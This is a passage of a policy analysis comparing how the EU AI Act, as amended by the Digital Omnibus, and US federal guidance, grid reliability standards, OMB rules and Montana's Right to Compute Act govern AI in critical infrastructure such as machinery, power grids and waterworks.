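In the largest change of scope, the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must now add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

Industry had campaigned for a change of this kind. In March, DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) complained that makers of machinery, medical technology and radio equipment would have to demonstrate compliance under two sets of rules. Parliament was sympathetic and, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), wanted the assessment procedures in sectoral law to become the main route for regulated products generally.

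The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the change. Writing for the confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and so never applies the emergency brake, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the AI Act would require testing and logs for such a system, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules for AI yet. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not contain. They also warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking.

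Their claim that the change leaves a temporary gap is only partly convincing. The AI Act's own duties for regulated products do not start until August 2028, so a gap will open only if the Commission is late. Their objection to the official reason is stronger. In recital 42, the legislators justify the change by saying that the two laws might overlap. But in recital 37 they say that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, and they list the provisions that already let manufacturers combine the two sets of procedures.

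The unions also have reason to worry about what the Commission will transfer. Recital 42 lists the technical requirements and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not list Article 26, which requires employers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and to tell workers about it. General workplace safety law still applies, but it was not written for AI.

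The change could also affect infrastructure, because waterworks and power stations use many machines. For example, a pump's self-learning safety function could be high-risk through the machinery route and also protect a city's water supply. Under Article 2(2), most of the AI Act does not apply to systems that are high-risk through Section B products. The article has no rule for such a system that also falls under Annex III, and Article 43(3) settles that overlap only for Section A. The sensible reading is that the infrastructure duties still apply, because the legislators wanted to remove duplicate product rules and gave no sign of wanting to exempt waterworks. But a pump maker could argue that the duties don't apply.

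### Which requests succeeded, and did lobbying cause the changes?

The table compares the main requests with the law as it now stands.

| Request | Result for infrastructure |
|---|---|
| Keep telecoms AI out of the high-risk class as a rule (GSMA and ETNO) | Not met |
| Exclude supportive algorithms (Eurelectric) | Partly met by Article 6(1a), unless failure would endanger health and safety |
| Exclude indirect damage and damage by third parties (Connect Europe and the GSMA) | Not in the law, but the draft guidelines have similar limits |
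| Allow a year after standards and guidelines (Connect Europe and the GSMA) | Not guaranteed, because the dates are fixed |
| Use August 2028 for both routes (Connect Europe and the GSMA) | Not met; infrastructure systems come eight months earlier |
| Extend the deadline by at least 24 months (*Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*) | Partly met, with 16 months |
| Allow a 48-month transition (DIGITALEUROPE) | Partly met, with 40 months; regulated products get 48 |

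The fact that lobbyists got the delay they requested does not prove that their lobbying caused it. The official reason, given in recital 2, is that standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They were indeed late, and governments had their own reasons to avoid enforcing rules without them. In the same recital, the legislators acknowledge outside influence in general terms, saying that consultations with stakeholders revealed a need for further measures, but they do not say who asked for what.

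The German AI association KIBV (2026), which as a lobby group has an interest in claiming credit, wrote in March that several of the proposed amendments "directly respond" to its positions. It named four, but three did not become law as proposed. Legislators kept the registration duty for exempt systems in a simpler version, kept a duty on companies to support AI literacy, and replaced the conditional start of the high-risk rules with fixed dates. The fourth, wider use of regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), became law.

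The evidence that lobbying influenced the law is stronger for machinery. Ståhl and Romani attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, and the joint letter shows that industry was pressing for relief in the month when both institutions settled their positions. But the letter's signatories also wanted relief for medical technology and radio equipment, and the legislators moved neither to Section B. Lobbying probably helped, but something else must explain why it worked for one industry and not the others. The only reason the legislators give in recital 42 is the "specific nature" of machinery, which explains very little.

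### The consultations on the guidelines

The draft guidelines are another place to look for influence, because the Commission asked for views before and after writing them. The German Bar Association (2025) reproduced the Commission's 2025 questionnaire in its reply. The questionnaire's part on regulated products already listed all six functions that the draft later used for infrastructure. The Commission therefore had the core of its test before industry replied.

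The questionnaire referred to situations that "may lead to physical harm", while the draft's infrastructure test requires that they may directly cause it. This is close to what Eurelectric wanted, but the Commission could have taken "directly" from Recital 55. The exclusion of components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties is stronger evidence of industry influence, because it closely resembles the telecoms request of October 2025 and Recital 55 contains nothing like it.

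The German Bar Association had also asked whether an AI system in a gas processing plant stops being a safety component if backup systems take over when it fails, and had raised the case of cameras that detect damage to bridges. The draft addresses both points but does not specify how much a backup must be able to do.

The consultation on the draft guidelines was due to end on 23 June 2026, according to CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines*, but the Commission kept it open for another month. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups still saw legal uncertainty and a risk that the guidelines would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. That complaint fits the infrastructure part poorly, because *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann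 FitzGerald, describes the infrastructure test as a "narrow gateway".

The European Commission has not yet published final guidelines following the responses, and its *Critical Infrastructure* page still refers providers to the draft. Even if the final guidelines appear by the end of 2026, infrastructure operators and their suppliers will have about eleven months to apply them, slightly less than the year the telecoms associations wanted.

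## How does the United States approach differ, and is it faster?

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's infrastructure entry. As of early December 2026, no federal statute sets AI-specific duties for private companies that run power grids, waterworks, roads or data networks. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. For now, operators follow older safety and reliability rules that apply whether or not they use AI, along with voluntary advice about AI.

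A private US utility can install an AI tool without any federal AI paperwork. But a European utility does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027, so most of the legal difference in speed will not take effect before then.

### The voluntary guidance

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes voluntary responsibilities for 16 sectors, divided among five groups that include cloud providers and AI developers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still listed the framework in its *Partner AI Publications* in September 2025, but it has never been binding. Geller (2026) reports in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that DHS proposed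 another infrastructure framework in July 2026 to replace one that the Trump administration had eliminated. The new proposal appears to concern cooperation between government and industry on security, so it is not a successor to the AI framework.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends policies to federal agencies and places no duties on operators. It calls for faster AI adoption and a larger grid, and proposes a centre where infrastructure companies can share information about threats to AI security.

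The most detailed advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. CISA wrote the guidance with other US agencies and with partners in six countries, two of them in the EU: Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. According to its disclaimer, any action taken under the guidance is voluntary.

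Much of the advice resembles the AI Act. Operators should test a system away from live equipment, log its inputs and outputs, learn how often it misses problems or raises false alarms, and set thresholds at which control reverts to conventional automation. The main difference is that the AI Act puts most duties on the maker, while CISA tells the buyer to negotiate for similar things: details of the AI features, notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice, and the power to switch those features off. A large grid company can insist on such terms, but a small town's water utility may have to accept the standard contract.

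The guidance is stricter than the Act on one point. It says large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The AI Act doesn't exclude any type of model from this work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more advice. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile that will apply NIST's voluntary AI framework to critical infrastructure. The profile will address needs such as predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation, and help operators tell suppliers what they require. According to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026), CISA also promises guidance on supply-chain security, but its plan mentions AI only briefly.

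### The rules that bind operators

Electricity has the strongest binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Congress created this system in 2005, after the blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. One cause was alarm software in an Ohio control room that failed without the operators noticing. The standards require grid companies, whatever software they use, to employ certified operators, to check regularly whether the grid could survive the loss of a line, and to control changes to important computers.

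NERC's newest proposals address AI as a user of electricity and do not regulate its use in control rooms. In July 2026 FERC ordered mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The version that passed its final ballot in October would apply to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

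A US regulator can move quickly when it already has the power to act. NERC took about four months from the order to the proposal, whereas the EU will have taken more than six years from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act to the start of the infrastructure duties. The comparison overstates the US advantage, because NERC was adding to an existing system for one industry while the EU was writing a general law.

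The federal government has also claimed power over equipment already in use. An executive order of 26 August 2026 declared a national emergency over foreign-produced grid equipment. The order covers equipment at 69 kilovolts and above and includes software and firmware, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*. It could require operators to isolate or replace installed equipment (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump admin moves to block risky foreign technology from US power grid*). The order addresses sabotage, whether or not the equipment uses AI, but it could cover a foreign-made AI control system. The AI Act, by contrast, largely exempts older systems until their design changes significantly.

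Other sectors have fewer federal rules. Federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated controls, and telecoms companies must report major outages. These duties also apply whether or not AI is used. States and cities run most traffic signals.

### The binding AI rules for federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set binding AI rules for federal agencies in April 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure or in traffic control is high-impact, but an agency can rebut this in writing.

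Before using such a system, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where feasible, provide a fail-safe. If a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop it.

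OMB asks for more than the AI Act does in some respects. It requires an independent reviewer, and it makes agencies consider privacy and civil rights even for infrastructure AI, which the Act exempts from its fundamental rights assessment. But OMB allows more exceptions. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

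The deadline for US agencies was April 2026, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. That is about twenty months before the EU's duties for infrastructure begin, so the US government was faster to regulate its own systems. But a later administration can rewrite the White House memo without Congress's approval.

### Montana's law and the effort to override the states

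Montana has a law on the use of AI to control critical infrastructure, and it covers private operators. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), an organisation that uses a "critical artificial intelligence system" to control such a facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The organisation doesn't have to write the policy until after it deploys the system, and the act sets no penalty for not writing one.

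The bill introduced in the Montana Legislature was much stricter than the final act. It required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill. The final act's main purpose is to limit the state's power to restrict computing.

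Even the remaining duty in Montana's act may not cover much. A system is "critical" only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. Colorado's 2024 AI law used that phrase for decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, AI that opens circuit breakers would probably fall outside the act. The act also exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, in wording very close to Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act.

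The federal government wants fewer state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, though an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft targets laws on AI development. Montana's duty falls on those who use AI, so it might survive. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, although the elections could lead to a federal standard.

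### AI that switches a transmission grid

Grid operators open and close circuit breakers to isolate a damaged line or move power away from an overloaded one. Suppose a company sells an AI system that recommends these steps, and later a version that carries them out. The table covers three buyers, including the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency within the Energy Department that runs most of the high-voltage lines in the Pacific Northwest.

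| | EU grid company, new high-risk system from December 2027 | Private US grid company | Bonneville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The maker assesses its own system | No AI-specific approval | An internal reviewer comments and an official accepts the risk |
| Documents | Technical file, risk analysis, accuracy figures and logs | Records under the reliability standards | The same records, plus test results and an AI impact assessment |
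| After a failure | The maker reports a serious incident, usually within 15 days | The company reports large outages, whatever the cause | The same outage reports, plus a duty to stop AI use that breaks OMB's rules |

The version that recommends switching is probably high-risk in the EU if its purpose is to prevent dangerous overloads and the buyer is a designated critical entity. Its advice is at least as close to critical grid decisions as the anomaly detector that the Commission's draft guidelines include as high-risk.

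In the US, the distinction between AI that recommends actions and AI that takes them matters mainly in the voluntary guidance. CISA suggests that operators pass an AI system's recommendations through their existing procedures for approving changes. It urges caution with AI that acts directly, because problems can grow before anyone notices them, and suggests safety thresholds and points at which a person can step in. A private company can ignore this advice as long as it meets the reliability standards.

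Some protective systems must act in a fraction of a second, so requiring a person to approve every action would defeat their purpose. OMB says that requiring approval before such a mechanism activates would not be practicable. The AI Act doesn't require prior approval either, as long as people can override the system.

Suppose the automatic version misreads a sensor and opens the wrong breaker. Power shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload and disconnect in turn, and 200,000 customers lose electricity for six hours. Nobody is hurt and no equipment burns out.

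The US company must report this outage to the Energy Department, which requires a report when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour. If the company broke a reliability standard, it can face a penalty of more than $1 million per violation per day. Under the AI Act, the maker may not have to report the outage, because the disruption was serious but reversible. European electricity law has its own procedures for large disturbances, so the blackout would still be noticed, but the authority that supervises the AI might never learn that the AI caused it. US outage reporting has a similar weakness, because it is designed to record lost power rather than to examine a model.

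For this system, the US rules are better for dealing with the blackout, but the EU rules do more to keep a badly tested product out of the control room. A private US company has good reason to test the system because it is liable for the grid's performance, but testing may be hard if the vendor will not disclose how the model works or what data it was trained on.

### The arguments about pace

Rising demand for electricity is the most urgent argument for speed. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports NERC's forecast that new data centres will help raise peak demand by 24%, and a warning from NERC's president of a "five-alarm fire" for reliability. The energy lead at Amazon's cloud business says utilities can use AI to clear grid backlogs, according to Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026). Amazon has an interest in this, since it sells AI services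 and needs power for its data centres.

Sheh and Stanley write that infrastructure will increasingly rely on technologies such as AI to meet demands for safety, reliability and capacity. The Montana Legislature also considers computing important for economic growth and for keeping an edge over adversarial nations. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* reports that Greg Barbaccia, OMB's chief information officer, defended the federal rules as a response to "a widening gap in adopting AI".

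CISA and its partners warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and that linking automated actions more tightly raises the risk of cascading failure. WaterISAC, the US water sector's security network, says in its notice *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. In *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*, Beard (2025) quotes Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, as saying that AI's promise "must be matched with vigilance".

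CISA wants precautions before deployment but, unlike the European trade unions, does not call for a law to require them. Ståhl and Romani argue that a technical standard for machinery cannot replace a legal duty, and their argument applies equally to a voluntary guide.

The two sides are often talking about different tools. A program that speeds up grid connection studies or forecasts demand could ease the backlogs, and the EU's draft guidelines would leave most such programs outside the high-risk class. The warnings about cascading failure apply mainly to AI that controls equipment or that operators trust in an emergency. The two sides do conflict over systems such as automatic switching, which might let existing lines carry more power but might also spread a fault across them.

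For those systems, a careful US utility would already do much of what the AI Act requires. It would test the AI on recorded data, run it alongside human operators for a season, and keep a fallback. The Act would also require paperwork from the AI's maker, but the maker usually wouldn't have to wait for outside approval. Much of the time a company could save in the US would therefore come from skipping precautions that CISA recommends.

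### What adoption figures can show

General business surveys are a poor guide to whether US utilities adopt AI faster. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys enterprises with at least ten employees once a year and asks whether they use any of several AI technologies. The US Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, includes smaller employers and asks about recent use. The results are not directly comparable, even for the same industry.

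Both surveys are also too broad for this purpose, because they count a water company that uses a chatbot to answer customers the same as one whose AI controls its valves. A useful survey would record which of a utility's AI systems can affect physical equipment, whether those systems only recommend actions or carry them out, and when they entered service.

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027, so no survey can yet measure their effect in operation. If American utilities are ahead today, the cause must be something else, perhaps company size, investment budgets or the growth of data centres.

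The approaching deadline could still affect adoption. Some European utilities may postpone purchases until the guidelines and standards are final. Some makers may hurry to sell a first unit before the deadline so that the model is exempt. A rise in European adoption in late 2027, followed by a fall in 2028, could therefore reflect the timing of sales more than the cost of complying. A better test would compare high-risk tools with similar tools that are not classed as high-risk, in the same countries, over several years before and after the duties begin.
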